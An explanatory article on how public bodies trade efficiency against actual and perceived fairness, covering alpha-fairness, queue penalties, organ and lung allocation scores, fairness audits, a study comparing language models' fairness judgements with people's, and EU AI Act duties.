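Once a public body decides to take unfairness into account, its engineers have to turn that decision into a formula or rule. The standard formulas balance the total benefit against how evenly it is distributed. They leave out how people feel about the result, so an operator who wants to include that has to do so another way.

### From the largest total to equal gains

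Suppose a clinic has ten hours of physiotherapy to divide between Leo and Mia. Each hour gives Leo two points of mobility or Mia one. The clinic gets the largest total, 20 points, by giving all ten hours to Leo.

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, examine a family of objectives, known as alpha-fairness, that runs from this result to equal gains. (Bertsimas later helped to design Boston's timetable.) The optimiser picks the allocation with the highest value of

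W = Σ uᵢ^(1 − α) / (1 − α)

where uᵢ is what person i gains and α is a number, zero or higher, that expresses the operator's aversion to inequality. At α = 1 this would mean dividing by zero, so the sum of the logarithms of the gains takes its place.

When α is 0, W is the total gain. With a higher α, an extra point raises W more if it goes to someone who has gained little. At α = 1, known as proportional fairness, the optimiser moves time from Leo to Mia as long as her gain rises by a larger percentage than his falls. As α grows without limit, only the smallest gain matters, and Leo and Mia end up with equal gains.

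The price of fairness is the share of the best achievable total that the clinic loses:

price = (best total − total under the fairness rule) / best total

| α | Leo's gain | Mia's gain | Total | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 13.3 | 3.3 | 16.7 | 17% |
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 25% |
| 2 | 8.3 | 5.9 | 14.1 | 29% |
| No limit | 6.7 | 6.7 | 13.3 | 33% |

Bertsimas and colleagues also define a price of efficiency, which is how far the smallest gain falls below the highest level at which the operator could have set it. They prove limits on both prices for problems in which every party could gain equally much if the operator served it alone. With four parties, their formulas give these worst cases:

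| α | Largest possible loss in the total | Largest possible loss for the worst-off party |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18% | 83% |
| 1 | 25% | 56% |
| 2 | 30% | 32% |
| No limit | 36% | 0% |

An operator could set the largest acceptable loss in the total and choose the highest α that stays within it. Bertsimas and colleagues point out that with four parties, anyone who wants an α above 2 may as well equalise gains, because the total can't fall much further.

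Leo and Mia don't meet the condition of equal potential, since he could gain 20 points and she could gain only 10. For two parties with equal potential, equalising gains would reduce the total gain by at most 11%. The reduction also depends on the units. If the clinic measured each patient's progress as a share of the most that patient could achieve, an hour would give either of them a tenth of their possible progress, and an equal split would not reduce the total.

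Bertsimas and colleagues tried the method on air traffic. In bad weather, the American aviation authority rations landing slots by the original schedule, which is a kind of first come, first served. Using real flight data for four airlines, they found that minimising total delay would reduce it by about 10%, but some airlines would gain nothing. Equalising the gains gave all four airlines almost the same reduction, with a fairly small loss in the total reduction.

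None of these objectives accounts for how fair people think the allocation is. At α = 1, the clinic's optimiser would give Mia five hours whether or not she knew Leo's share or anyone had explained the split. She might resent those five hours if her therapist hadn't listened to her, yet accept three from one who had. A designer can account for perceived fairness by adding a penalty to the objective, setting a hard limit, holding a lottery among people who are nearly tied, or changing the procedure around the optimiser.

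### A charge for each overtaking

An office can add a penalty to its objective for something that people resent, such as being overtaken:

cost = total minutes of waiting + p × number of overtakings

Here p is the number of extra minutes of waiting that the office will accept to avoid one overtaking. In the three-person line, where A needs 10 minutes, B needs 2 and C needs 3, only three of the six orders are worth considering, because each of the others has a longer total wait than one of these three and at least as many overtakings.

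| Order of service | Total wait (minutes) | Overtakings |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 22 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 14 | 1 |
| B, C, A | 7 | 2 |

Letting B overtake A saves 8 minutes, and letting C overtake her too saves another 7. If p is above 8, the optimiser keeps the order of arrival. Between 7 and 8 it allows one overtaking, and below 7 it allows both. Keeping the order of arrival adds 15 minutes to the three people's total wait.

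The formula gives every overtaking the same penalty, even though A is overtaken both times. The office could increase the penalty when the same person is overtaken again. If the first overtaking adds 5 minutes and the second adds 10, the three orders score 22, 19 and 22, so the optimiser chooses the lowest and lets only B go ahead. The office could also remove the penalty for overtakings that people accept, such as those in an express lane, but it would need evidence that they accept them.

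Customers can game the penalty by understating how long their business will take or by splitting it into several short visits. The office can game it by choosing when to record an arrival. If it registers A only after checking her papers, B and C may officially have come first. If A gives up and goes home, the office must still count her, or it could reduce its penalty by driving people away.

### Limits that the optimiser may not cross

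A hard limit excludes some allocations however much time they would save. If nobody may be overtaken more than once, the best remaining order is B, A, C, with a total wait of 14 minutes. If nobody may wait more than ten minutes, A has to go last, because B or C would otherwise wait at least 12. Putting A last breaks the first limit, so no order satisfies both, although each limit seems reasonable.

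The office could instead limit how much anyone loses compared with being served in order of arrival. With a three-minute limit, B may overtake A, who loses two minutes, but C may not. Michelle Wu proposed such a limit for Boston schools, whose start times would move by no more than an hour. Group shares, which reserve part of the housing supply for each category of need, are also hard limits.

Under a penalty, the office will accept only so much extra waiting to prevent an overtaking, but under a hard limit it must accept any amount. If A needed ten hours and B one minute, a ban on overtaking would still make B wait the full ten hours behind A.

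*Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation* (Okada, 2026) applies a limit on losses to regions that merge their transplant waiting lists. Merging reduces waste, because an organ with no suitable recipient in one region may have one in another. But in Okada's model, a rule that treats all patients equally can send so many organs out of regions with many donors that patients there do worse than before. Okada therefore requires that no region lose by joining, and gives an algorithm that finds a nearly optimal policy under that condition.

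The limit gives every region a reason to take part, and the gains from merging can be large enough to meet it. But under it, patients in regions with few donors get fewer organs than they would if the rule treated everyone equally. A region could also try to keep more organs by exaggerating how well it would do alone.

Limits on waiting times can be gamed in a different way. Staff have a reason to call someone in just before the deadline, but no reason to hurry for someone who has already passed it. Guarantees for groups can fail because of how the operator calculates them. *Promoting Fair Online Resource Allocation with Indivisible Units* (Averbakh, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two groups that need the same amount on average. In one version, the first group requests one unit every day, while the second requests 100 units on one day in a hundred and nothing on the rest.

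Suppose the operator always serves the first group and never the second. If days without a request count as fully served, the second group has an average service rate of 99%. Dividing everything it received by everything it requested gives the true rate, which is zero.

Averbakh and colleagues use the second calculation to show how much an operator can promise. If total demand, weighted by each group's priority, equals the supply, a group with top priority can count on at least half of what it is expected to request, however requests vary over time. If the pattern of requests is stable, it can count on at least 63%. But the operator can reach these levels only by partly filling some requests, which is possible with food boxes but not with a single flat.

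### Drawing lots among people who are nearly tied

Small differences in a score can produce very different results. En, Faenza and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Online Resource Allocation*, describe two refugees with nearly identical profiles. An optimiser might send one to a city with plenty of jobs and the other to a remote area, because it is saving the remaining city places for someone who has yet to arrive. They propose giving similar people similar chances by requiring that

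difference in expected outcomes ≤ d / γ

where d is how different the two people are and γ is how strict the rule is.

Suppose each refugee would have a 60% chance of work in the city and a 20% chance in the remote area, and that the city has one place. If d is 0.1 and γ is 1, their overall chances of work may differ by at most 10 percentage points. The optimiser can then give the first refugee at most a 62.5% chance of the city place, which leaves the second with 37.5%. Without the rule, one would have a 100% chance of the city place and the other none.

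In this case the lottery doesn't reduce efficiency, because both would benefit equally from the city. In general, a stricter rule can reduce efficiency more, but En and colleagues prove that the loss has a limit for any given γ. In their tests using survey data on refugees in Kenya, Uganda and Ethiopia, large improvements in fairness often reduced total employment only marginally. Jain and colleagues' draw among Swiss jobseekers led to a similarly small loss of efficiency.

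The rule equalises only chances, so one refugee still goes to the remote area after the draw. It also compares only people who arrive in the same batch, so someone who came a week later may have had much better odds.

Drawing lots makes some gaming less rewarding. Under a strict cut-off, a single exaggerated answer can turn certain refusal into a certain place, but in a weighted draw it only improves the odds a little. Officials can still game a draw, though. Whoever defines d can define it so that a favoured applicant counts as nearly tied with people who have much stronger claims, and an office that draws in private can repeat the draw until it likes the result.

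### Reasons, a say and appeals

The office can leave the formula alone and let applicants comment on the objective, correct their records, receive reasons and appeal. These steps address what people complained about in Boston and on the kidney list more directly than changing α would.

Explanations and appeals take staff time, and successful appeals also require places to give out. Suppose a housing office turns down 1,000 people. If it takes five minutes to prepare a personal explanation for each of them, that is about 83 hours of work. If 100 people appeal and each case takes two hours, that adds 200 hours. If ten of them win, the office needs ten flats, so it must either keep some empty in reserve or make those ten people wait for the next ones. Either way, those flats can't go to other applicants.

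An office can game this part by giving reasons that sound good but did not affect the result. Engineers can check for that by changing the stated fact and running the optimiser again. If the office told an applicant that her household was too small, her ranking should improve when they enter a larger one. A consultation can also be meaningless if it happens after the office has fixed the objective or covers only goals that nobody would oppose.

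Appeals also favour people who are confident, well informed and able to take a morning off. If these people win more often for those reasons, the appeals process will introduce new mistakes.

### When a small departure from equality saves a lot

How much a fairness rule reduces efficiency depends on why the two conflict. *Sequential Fair Allocation With Replenishments* (Onyeze, Sinclair and colleagues, 2025) studies a case in which a tiny concession makes a very large difference. In its model, a food bank with limited storage receives unpredictable donations. It throws food away when the store overflows and has to buy more when the store runs out. Envy in this model is the gap between the largest and smallest amounts of food that anyone ever receives, not a feeling.

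If everyone must get exactly the same share, the food bank does best by always handing out the average donation per person. Waste and shortages then fall only in proportion to 1/M, where M is the storage capacity. If shares may differ by a small amount Δ, the food bank can give Δ/2 more than usual when the store is filling up and Δ/2 less when it is running low. The losses then fall roughly as

e^(−cΔM)

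where c is a constant.

A simplified version of the model shows how large the difference is. Suppose the store gains or loses one crate a day. With equal shares, a gain and a loss are equally likely. With slightly unequal shares, 55% of the changes bring the store back towards half full. The share of days on which it is completely empty or completely full is then:

| Storage capacity | Equal shares | Slightly unequal shares |
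|---|---|---|
| 20 crates | 9.5% | 3.1% |
| 40 crates | 4.9% | 0.4% |
| 80 crates | 2.5% | 0.007% |

A family that gets 9.9 kilos of food instead of 10.1 probably won't notice, so insisting on exact equality here would waste food to prevent an unfairness that almost nobody perceives.

The result depends on a fluctuating supply of something the operator can store and divide, and a kidney can be neither stored nor divided. The three-person line also offers no large early gain for a small loss of fairness, because the first overtaking saves 8 minutes and the second saves 7, and A would certainly notice either. An operator should therefore work out the whole curve for its own service before assuming that a little flexibility will be enough.

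### Asking the public about food assistance

An operator that uses a penalty needs an exchange rate between equity and efficiency. In *Popular Support for Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Resource Allocation*, Koenecke, Giannella and colleagues asked Americans about a real trade-off. GetCalFresh, run by the non-profit Code for America, helps Californians apply for food assistance and finds many of them through Google advertisements. In San Diego, about 23% of adults below the poverty line speak mainly Spanish at home, but under Google's default settings Spanish speakers made up only about 7% of the applicants the advertisements brought in.

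Reaching them costs more. In the researchers' experiments, an application cost 3.8 times as much through Spanish advertisements as through English ones under one bidding method, and 1.4 times as much under another. With the first method, a daily budget of about $400 would produce:

| Use of the budget | English-speaking applicants | Spanish-speaking applicants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on English advertisements | 36 | 3 | 39 |
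| 80% English, 20% Spanish | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| Enough Spanish for a 23% share | 24 | 7 | 31 |
| All on Spanish advertisements | 7 | 13 | 20 |

Matching the 23% share would therefore mean about eight fewer applicants a day, a price of fairness of roughly 20%. Each equal step along this line reduces efficiency by the same amount, whereas at the food bank the first step reduces it only slightly.

The researchers recruited 2,000 Democrats and Republicans online, and 1,532 passed the attention and comprehension checks. Each participant saw six possible divisions of the budget, two at a time, and chose the better of each pair. One group saw options that reflected the costlier bidding method, which the researchers describe as six English speakers for each Spanish speaker. Another saw options that reflected the cheaper method, which they describe as three for one. The remaining groups saw invented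 costs.

After adjustment to match the American population, the share of people who most often chose the division with the most applicants was:

| | Three for one | Six for one |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 26% | 27% |
| Republicans | 46% | 48% |

A majority in both parties was thus willing to give up some applicants to reach more Spanish speakers. But the answers barely changed when the stated cost doubled. If respondents had a definite exchange rate in mind, they should have become less willing to make this trade as the cost rose. They seem to have been aiming for a share that looked fair, and among Democrats the most popular division was the one closest to 23%.

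Another question gave the opposite result. When participants had to choose between helping one Spanish speaker and helping three or six English speakers, most members of both parties chose the larger number. Koenecke and colleagues reasonably argue that this question is a poor guide to policy, because the real choice is between whole campaigns that reach many people in both groups. But the numbers also differed. In the daily figures for the costlier method, moving the whole budget to Spanish advertisements loses 29 English speakers and gains 10 Spanish speakers, a ratio of about three to one rather than six to one. Some people may have rejected the harsher trade-off and accepted the milder one without being inconsistent.

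The survey was in English and did not focus on people who receive food assistance, so most participants were judging a programme for others. They may also have chosen answers they thought the researchers would like. They judged how to distribute help between groups, not how unfairly anyone felt treated. An English speaker who never sees an advertisement doesn't know she missed it. Despite these limitations, GetCalFresh changed its advertising budget to bring in roughly the 23% share.

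### Other sources of an exchange rate

Surveys can ask for a rate more directly. *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (2022) describes one in which Mexican residents filled in price lists for pairs of households that differed in one respect, such as income or whether they were indigenous. Suppose someone would rather give 1,000 pesos to a poor household than 1,200 to a richer one, but would choose the richer one if it got 1,500. Her answers imply that a peso for the poor household is worth between 1.2 and 1.5 pesos for the richer one. An office could use the same method for overtaking by asking how many minutes other people should give up to spare someone from being overtaken.

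The advantage of using observed behaviour is that people bear the consequences of what they do. But in the emergency department that Batt and Terwiesch studied, being overtaken had no measurable effect on departures, so a rate based on departures would value being overtaken at about zero minutes. Patients who mind being overtaken may still stay because they need a doctor, and people on a kidney list can hardly leave at all. Behaviour gives a better rate for services that people can easily do without.

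In deliberation, a group hears evidence, questions experts and argues before it decides. Its members can discover that they misunderstood the choice, which neither a survey nor a record of departures allows. But deliberation is slow, and a few confident people can dominate a small group. The Seattle dialysis committee deliberated and still favoured people of higher economic status.

### Five more points for nearby lungs

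The American system for allocating lungs publishes the weights it uses to trade off competing goals. Since 2023, it has given each patient a composite score for each donor organ, and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer. Beforehand, Valapour and colleagues simulated how different weights for medical urgency, survival and efficiency might affect patients, and presented the results to the transplant network's lung committee. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026) reports early evidence that transplants increased and deaths on the waiting list fell after the score was introduced.

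Placement efficiency, one component of the Lung Composite Allocation Score, gives points to patients whose hospitals are close to the donor's. In November 2025, the network's board raised the component's weight from 10% to 15% and cut the other weights in proportion. HRSA's *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect* confirms that the new weights apply.

| Component | Previous weight | Current weight |
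|---|---|---|
| Risk of dying on the waiting list | 25% | 23.6% |
| Expected survival after the transplant | 25% | 23.6% |
| Biological difficulty of finding a match | 15% | 14.2% |
| Access for children and previous living donors | 25% | 23.6% |
| Placement efficiency | 10% | 15% |

Suppose Nora gets 60% of the available points for her risk of dying while she waits and 50% of those for efficiency. Omar, whose hospital is closer, gets 40% and 90%, and they are equal in all other respects. On these two components, Nora led under the previous weights by 20 points to 19. Under the current ones, Omar leads by 22.9 to 21.7. Nearness could previously make up for at most 40% of the full range of points for the risk of dying, and it can now make up for 64%. (The example assumes the same ratings before and after, although the board also changed how distance turns into points.)

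The change was only partly meant to save time and travel. HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* says that out-of-sequence allocation had risen after the score was introduced, and that giving more weight to distance should improve compliance. But as with an adaptive kidney list, an organisation may now be able to give the same lung to the same nearby patient in the proper order, which would leave the distant patient no better off.

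According to the Lung Transplant Foundation, a patients' group, the change took effect in May 2026 despite unanimous opposition from the lung committee, which includes transplant specialists and patients. The board used an emergency procedure, so the public could comment only afterwards. The group also says initial modelling pointed to more deaths among high-risk patients who are hard to match.

Many of the comments sent to HRSA object to how the board found the extra five points. Haytham Elgharably and Satish Chandrashekaran, who direct a lung transplant programme in Tampa, argue that hospitals unwilling to travel can already screen out distant offers, and that the change will hurt older patients who depend on a wide search. Another commenter, Neeraj Sinha, points out that patients with blood type O received fewer transplants after the score began, and that the network raised their points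 in September 2023 to correct this. The proportional cut removed some of those points, although blood type was unrelated to the problem the board wanted to solve.

Other commenters say that skipping had already declined because of closer scrutiny, in which case enforcing the old rule might have been enough. HRSA expects the new weights to reduce skipping but not end it.

### Who should choose the number

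Everyone who might set the rate has a reason to get it wrong. Operators benefit from the efficiency they measure. Applicants tend to prefer whichever rate moves them up the list, and members of the public aren't on the list themselves. Specialists understand the consequences best, but knowing how many patients a rule will save doesn't tell them how much extra risk it should be allowed to impose on someone who lives far from a donor.

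An accountable public body should probably make the final choice of rate, with specialists estimating the effects of each option and affected people helping to decide which losses count. The lung board had the authority to choose, but it overruled its specialists and heard from the public too late. It would also help to set the rate before anyone knows which cases it will affect. Bertsimas and colleagues recommend this for airlines because they would otherwise argue over which past days to use as a guide.

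People who disagree must still settle on one rule, and the method of combining their views can determine which rule they get. Suppose three members of a panel think that keeping one person from overtaking another in the queue is worth 0, 7.5 and 20 minutes of waiting. The average is 9.2, so the office would serve A, B and C in order of arrival, which only the third member wants. The middle value is 7.5, which lets B go first, and two of the three members prefer that to each of the other two orders. The third member could also raise the average by saying 100 instead of 20, but this would not change the middle value.

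Some people's preferences don't fit a single trade-off rate. In the food-assistance survey, many participants chose a division between the two extremes. Someone who valued each Spanish-speaking applicant at a fixed number of English-speaking ones would always have chosen one of the extremes. A minimum share would represent the participants who chose intermediate divisions better than a penalty would, while a penalty may suit people who object to each overtaking separately.

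A panel may not need to agree on an exact figure. In the three-person line, every rate above 8 minutes produces one order, and every rate below 7 produces another. The members could therefore consider whether keeping A from being overtaken at all is worth 8 minutes of other people's time. A real allocator has too many such thresholds to discuss one by one, so the office would have to pick a few typical cases and show who gains and who loses at each rate.

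## Checking an allocator for efficiency and for felt fairness

An office can choose a sensible rule and fail to follow it, or follow it and still leave applicants convinced they were cheated. So an audit needs both the office's records and applicants' opinions. The clinic's patients couldn't see that its double booking was unfair, and people in an emergency department often can't see that someone who arrived later is sicker.

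A full audit has five steps. The operator commits to a rule in advance and logs each decision. The auditor then examines the log, surveys applicants, and checks how they behaved.

### Committing to a rule

The operator should publish its priority rule, efficiency target and exchange rate before the audit period begins. Otherwise it can pick whichever rule best fits what its staff did.

An invented housing advice office has one adviser, who holds 15-minute interviews. It sorts visitors into three levels of urgency, with 1 the most urgent, and sees people at the same level in order of arrival. It aims for an average wait of no more than an hour and promises that nobody will wait more than 105 minutes. It accepts up to 20 minutes of total extra waiting to prevent each unexplained overtaking.

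The office should also decide in advance which groups it will compare, how large a gap would require action, and which questions its survey will include.

### Logging each decision

Staff record when each person arrived, their rank, when the adviser called them, and a code for the reason. They must not be able to overwrite an entry. American regulators rejected a fast-track rule for kidneys partly because later entries in the time record replaced earlier ones. The log should also include people who gave up and left. If a model produces the ranking, the office must record the model's version and exact instructions, or nobody can reproduce the result.

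This is the office's log for one morning:

| Person | Arrived | Urgency | Needs interpreter | Called | Wait (minutes) | Reason code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8:50 | 3 | Yes | 10:30 | 100 | Next in turn |
| B | 8:52 | 2 | No | 9:00 | 8 | Urgency |
| C | 8:55 | 3 | Yes | 10:45 | 110 | Next in turn |
| D | 8:58 | 2 | Yes | 9:45 | 47 | Urgency |
| E | 9:05 | 3 | Yes | 11:00 | 115 | Next in turn |
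| F | 9:10 | 1 | No | 9:15 | 5 | Urgency |
| G | 9:20 | 3 | No | 10:15 | 55 | None |
| H | 9:25 | 2 | No | 9:30 | 5 | Interpreter late |
| I | 9:40 | 3 | No | 11:15 | 95 | Next in turn |
| J | 9:50 | 1 | Yes | 10:00 | 10 | Urgency |

### Examining the log

For each person, the auditor lists everyone who arrived earlier but went in later, then checks whether the rule accounts for it.

| Person going ahead | Overtakings the rule explains | Unexplained overtakings |
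|---|---|---|
| B | A | |
| D | A, C | |
| F | A, C, D, E | |
| G | | A, C, E |
| H | A, C, E, G | D |
| J | A, C, E, G, I | |
| Total | 16 | 4 |

The auditor should also look for urgent latecomers who waited while the adviser saw someone less urgent. Such a wait breaks the rule even though no one is overtaken, but none occurred here.

The average wait was 55 minutes, so the office met its target. The average would have been the same if the adviser had followed the rule, because all the interviews take equally long. The efficiency figure therefore can't reveal the four unexplained overtakings. The longest waits are more informative, because C and E both waited longer than the promised 105 minutes, whereas under the rule nobody would have waited more than 100.

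People who needed an interpreter waited 76 minutes on average, and the others waited 34. Part of this gap comes from when people arrived and how urgent their cases were. To find out how much, the auditor calculates how long each group would have waited under the rule, which is 64 and 46 minutes on average. The gap would have been 19 minutes, and departures from the rule raised it to 43.

The exchange rate helps to judge those departures. At 9:30, D was next but the interpreter hadn't come. Suppose the interpreter arrived at 9:45. If the adviser had waited for D, all eight remaining interviews would have started 15 minutes later, adding 120 minutes of waiting to prevent one overtaking. That is far above the office's rate of 20, so it was reasonable to see H first. D lost nothing, since her interview couldn't have started before 9:45.

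G's case is different. The interpreter was there by 10:15, and seeing G early saved no time overall, because A, C and E each waited 15 minutes longer so that G could wait 45 minutes less. Nobody recorded why G was seen early.

The office could rewrite its rule to let people go ahead whenever they don't need an interpreter. All four overtakings would then count as explained, but people who need an interpreter would still wait just as long. The auditor therefore has to compare the groups' waiting times even when every overtaking is explained. A better remedy is to make sure the interpreter arrives on time.

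Two odd decisions in one morning could easily be chance, so an audit needs far more data. A language gap is quite plausible, though. In the emergency departments that Sangal and colleagues studied, staff passed over Spanish-speaking patients 6% more often than English speakers, after adjustment for urgency, crowding and other factors. Only 53% of all visits followed the stated order, with the patient neither passed over nor taken ahead of someone else. The researchers also corrected for the number of comparisons they made. Without that correction, an auditor who compares twenty groups at the usual 5% threshold should expect about one false alarm.

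Sometimes the operator doesn't hold the data needed to compare groups. In *Individual Patient Sociodemographic Characteristics Are Associated With Waiting Time to Physician Assessment*, Malmer, Fällman and colleagues (2025) used registry data to compare waits by characteristics such as age, sex and education across 1.74 million emergency visits in Stockholm. Few advice offices ask visitors about their education, so an auditor would need a similar source of data.

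### Surveying winners and losers

People rate a procedure more favourably when they have won, so the auditor must compare winners with winners and losers with losers. Suppose a housing office surveys 100 applicants from each of two groups and asks them to rate its fairness out of five:

| | Got a flat | Did not get a flat | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group X | 4.2 (60 people) | 3.0 (40 people) | 3.7 |
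| Group Y | 4.2 (20 people) | 3.0 (80 people) | 3.2 |

Group Y's average is half a point lower, but the gap disappears once the auditor controls for whether people got a flat. This suggests that the office treated both groups with similar courtesy. It doesn't show that the allocation was fair, because Group Y got a third as many flats. If that difference is unjustified, controlling for it hides Group Y's legitimate complaint. The auditor should report both comparisons and use the log to find out why Group Y got fewer flats.

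The survey also has to reach people who gave up, or it will miss many of the angriest. If losers reply less often than winners, the auditor should weight the answers to match the real share of losers.

The wording of a survey question can affect measured fairness more than a change in the office's service does. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) draws on an earlier experiment in which people received a share of some treasure. When people were asked whether the share was acceptable, 73% of the answers counted as judging it fair. When they could keep their share or swap it for someone else's, only 31% kept it. Some who wanted to swap may not have felt cheated, since a person can think a share fair and still prefer a better one. If an office changes its question between two surveys, it can't tell from the results whether its service has improved.

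### Checking what people did

The auditor then looks at how many people left, complained or appealed, and how many appeals succeeded. These figures need as much care as survey ratings. In Sangal and colleagues' data, patients who went ahead of others at their own level had 13% lower odds of leaving, so a low departure rate may partly mean that people who benefited from the office's mistakes were content.

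Successful appeals are the most useful of these figures because they show that the office made errors, but they don't show how many. Suppose an office refuses 1,000 people, 20 of them appeal and 10 win. The auditor then rechecks a random 100 of the 980 who didn't appeal and finds 6 wrong refusals. That implies about 59 mistakes nobody challenged, so appeals caught only about one mistake in seven. If those 59 people are mostly from one group, the office has a fairness problem that an auditor couldn't find by reading its complaints file.

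### Choosing a remedy

The log and the rechecked files show whether the allocation was fair, provided that the rule itself is defensible. The survey and people's behaviour show whether the allocation felt fair. Together they place the system in one of the four combinations:

| | Felt fair | Felt unfair |
|---|---|---|
| **Fair** | Keep the rule and repeat the audit | Keep the rule, give personal reasons and publish the results |
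| **Unfair** | Correct the allocation and tell the people who lost out, even if nobody complained | Correct the allocation first, then explain what changed |

Suppose the pattern in the advice office's log continues for months, but A, C and E rate the office as highly as everyone else does. They can't see other people's urgency levels, so they assume G's case was urgent. The office belongs in the lower left, but if it looked only at its ratings, it would do nothing about the pattern.

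An average can also put a system in the wrong cell. People who don't need an interpreter may be treated fairly and know it, while people who need one are treated unfairly without realizing it. The auditor should therefore place each large group separately. When a result is too close to call, it is better to collect more data than to force the system into a cell.

### Testing for false reassurance

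If people feel that an office's allocation is unfair, the office will probably try to explain it. A good explanation should help people tell a sound decision from a bad one. If it raises fairness ratings equally for sound and bad decisions, it only reassures people without helping them judge the decision.

The auditor can test this with past cases from the log, so no one has to be treated badly for the experiment. Half of the cases are sound, and half contain a known error, such as G's early interview. Participants imagine being the person who waited. They don't know which cases contain errors, and a random half of them also read the explanation that the office would have given. These invented ratings show two possible results:

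| | No explanation | With explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound decision | 3.0 | 3.8 | +0.8 |
| Bad decision, general explanation | 2.6 | 3.4 | +0.8 |
| Bad decision, specific explanation | 2.6 | 2.3 | −0.3 |

The measure is the change in ratings of sound decisions minus the change in ratings of bad ones. The general explanation might be "We see the most urgent people first, then go by arrival." It reassures A although it is false in her case, and it scores 0 because it raises both ratings by 0.8. The specific explanation is that someone at her level arrived later and went in first, and that staff recorded no reason. If it also raises ratings of sound decisions by 0.8 but lowers ratings of bad ones by 0.3, it scores 1.1.

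A small test can't reliably show whether an office's explanation is honest or misleading. If ratings typically vary by about one point and 100 people see each version, the score has a margin of error of about 0.4.

The office should replace an explanation that fails the test, even if satisfaction falls.

### Can a language model stand in for the public?

*Fair Like Us?* suggests that asking a language model how fair an allocation will seem would be a poor substitute for an agency surveying people, even though surveys are slow. Han and colleagues compared seven models with 150 people, mostly from the United States and Canada, on the same questions. Each model answered 1,500 times, once for each answer a person gave.

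In a typical question, four pirates divide ten items, and the model plays one of them. The whole treasure is worth $236 to the model's pirate, who receives a trophy and a jacket worth $73 to that pirate. The share is proportional because it exceeds $59, a quarter of the total. It is envy-free only if the pirate doesn't prefer anyone else's share. If another pirate has the diamond, the stone bust and the radio, which the model's pirate values at $101, the model's pirate has reason for envy. The researchers also tested weaker standards, such as whether the envy would disappear if one item were removed from the other pirate's share.

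The models matched the corresponding person's answer 55% to 67% of the time. More capable models did no better. Phi-4, a small open model, scored highest, and GPT-5.6 Terra, the most recent, scored 61%. Agreement was highest when a share was very small or very large, which is also when people agree with one another. The models were therefore least useful in disputed cases, where an agency would most want advice.

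The models ranked the standards in much the same order as people, but most were stricter. About half the time, people accepted shares that met only a weaker standard, while the advanced reasoning models almost never did. When a swap benefited both sides, people took it less than half the time and the models took it over 80% of the time. A substantial fraction of people made swaps that helped someone else but left themselves worse off, which most models never did.

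The question's wording affected the models too, but not always in the way it affected people. DeepSeek-R1 judged 25% of shares fair when asked whether they were acceptable and 46% when offered a swap, the reverse of the human pattern. The written reasoning of three models helps explain this. When shown only their own share, they mostly checked whether it was proportional, but when offered a swap, they mostly considered their own gain unless the allocation was envy-free.

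Training two models on people's answers didn't solve the problem. Phi-4 improved on some questions by copying the most common answer, and the other model became much worse at questions about swaps. Han and colleagues think the available data are too limited to teach a model the full range of human views.

An agency that takes advice from such a model could reject allocations that its applicants would accept. When four people want one flat, no allocation is envy-free, so a model that required envy-freeness would reject every option. The wording of the agency's instructions could also determine which standard the model applies, without anyone having chosen that standard. The wording should therefore count as part of the priority rule, and the auditor should rerun past cases with different wordings to see whether the ranking changes. Han and colleagues recommend asking the model to report its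 standard, which is useful but doesn't prove that the model applied the standard it reported.

The study's pirates all had the same needs, and each model judged its own share. A model advising a housing office would judge other people's claims, and need would matter most. The results are a good reason to test a model before relying on it, but they don't show how one would rank homeless households.

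### The law in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act applies its main requirements to systems it classes as high-risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, these include systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant and withdraw them, and systems for triaging emergency patients.

The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of examples, shows that a system can be high-risk just because it ranks people. It lists systems that prioritise applicants for social housing, distribute scarce hours of home care, or prioritise patients in an emergency department without making a clinical assessment. A chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular application is also high-risk, even though the handler makes the decision. A chatbot that only looks up facts, such as the applicant's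 age, is exempt if the handler reviews them. In August 2026 the Commission's guidance on classification was still a draft, according to the lawyer Jade Kowalski (2026).

Some of the allocators in the earlier cases probably fall outside these categories. A school timetable like Boston's sets pupils' hours but doesn't decide who gets into a school, and a clerk who adds up points by hand isn't using an AI system.

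Most of the high-risk duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A city that introduces a housing predictor in 2027 could therefore run it for almost three years before the duties apply.

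One postponed duty is the fundamental rights impact assessment. The European Commission's *Article 27* shows that a public body must complete it before first using a high-risk system. It has to describe:

- how it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups the system is likely to affect
- what harm those groups might suffer
- how people will oversee the system
- what it will do if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints

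The body must send the results to a regulator and update the assessment when circumstances change. It doesn't have to find out whether applicants think the system is fair, and the closest requirement is a complaints procedure.

The right to an explanation is in a different chapter, which was not postponed. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, people can ask what role a high-risk system played in a decision and what the decision's main elements were, if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date. But the rules that define which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so the right may be of little use before then. It also depends on people suspecting a problem, which the clinic's patients had no reason to do.

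The 2026 regulation makes it easier to compare groups. Operators may now process sensitive data, such as race or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect or correct serious bias and other data would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards. The regulation doesn't require operators of existing systems to check for bias.

The EU's general data protection law, the GDPR, already applies. The research programme AlgoSoc argues that it contains an equivalent right to an explanation, so the new right may add little in practice. The GDPR also comes closest to requiring operators to consider perceptions. An organisation assessing a risky use of personal data must seek the views of the people affected "where appropriate". That can mean a meeting with a few representatives before the system starts, and the organisation doesn't have to survey the people the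 system later turns down.

None of these laws requires an operator to measure perceived fairness. In Britain, the NHS Race and Health Observatory's *Observatory urges race equity to be central to the future of AI* (2026) recommends that health services involve patients from diverse communities early when they introduce AI.
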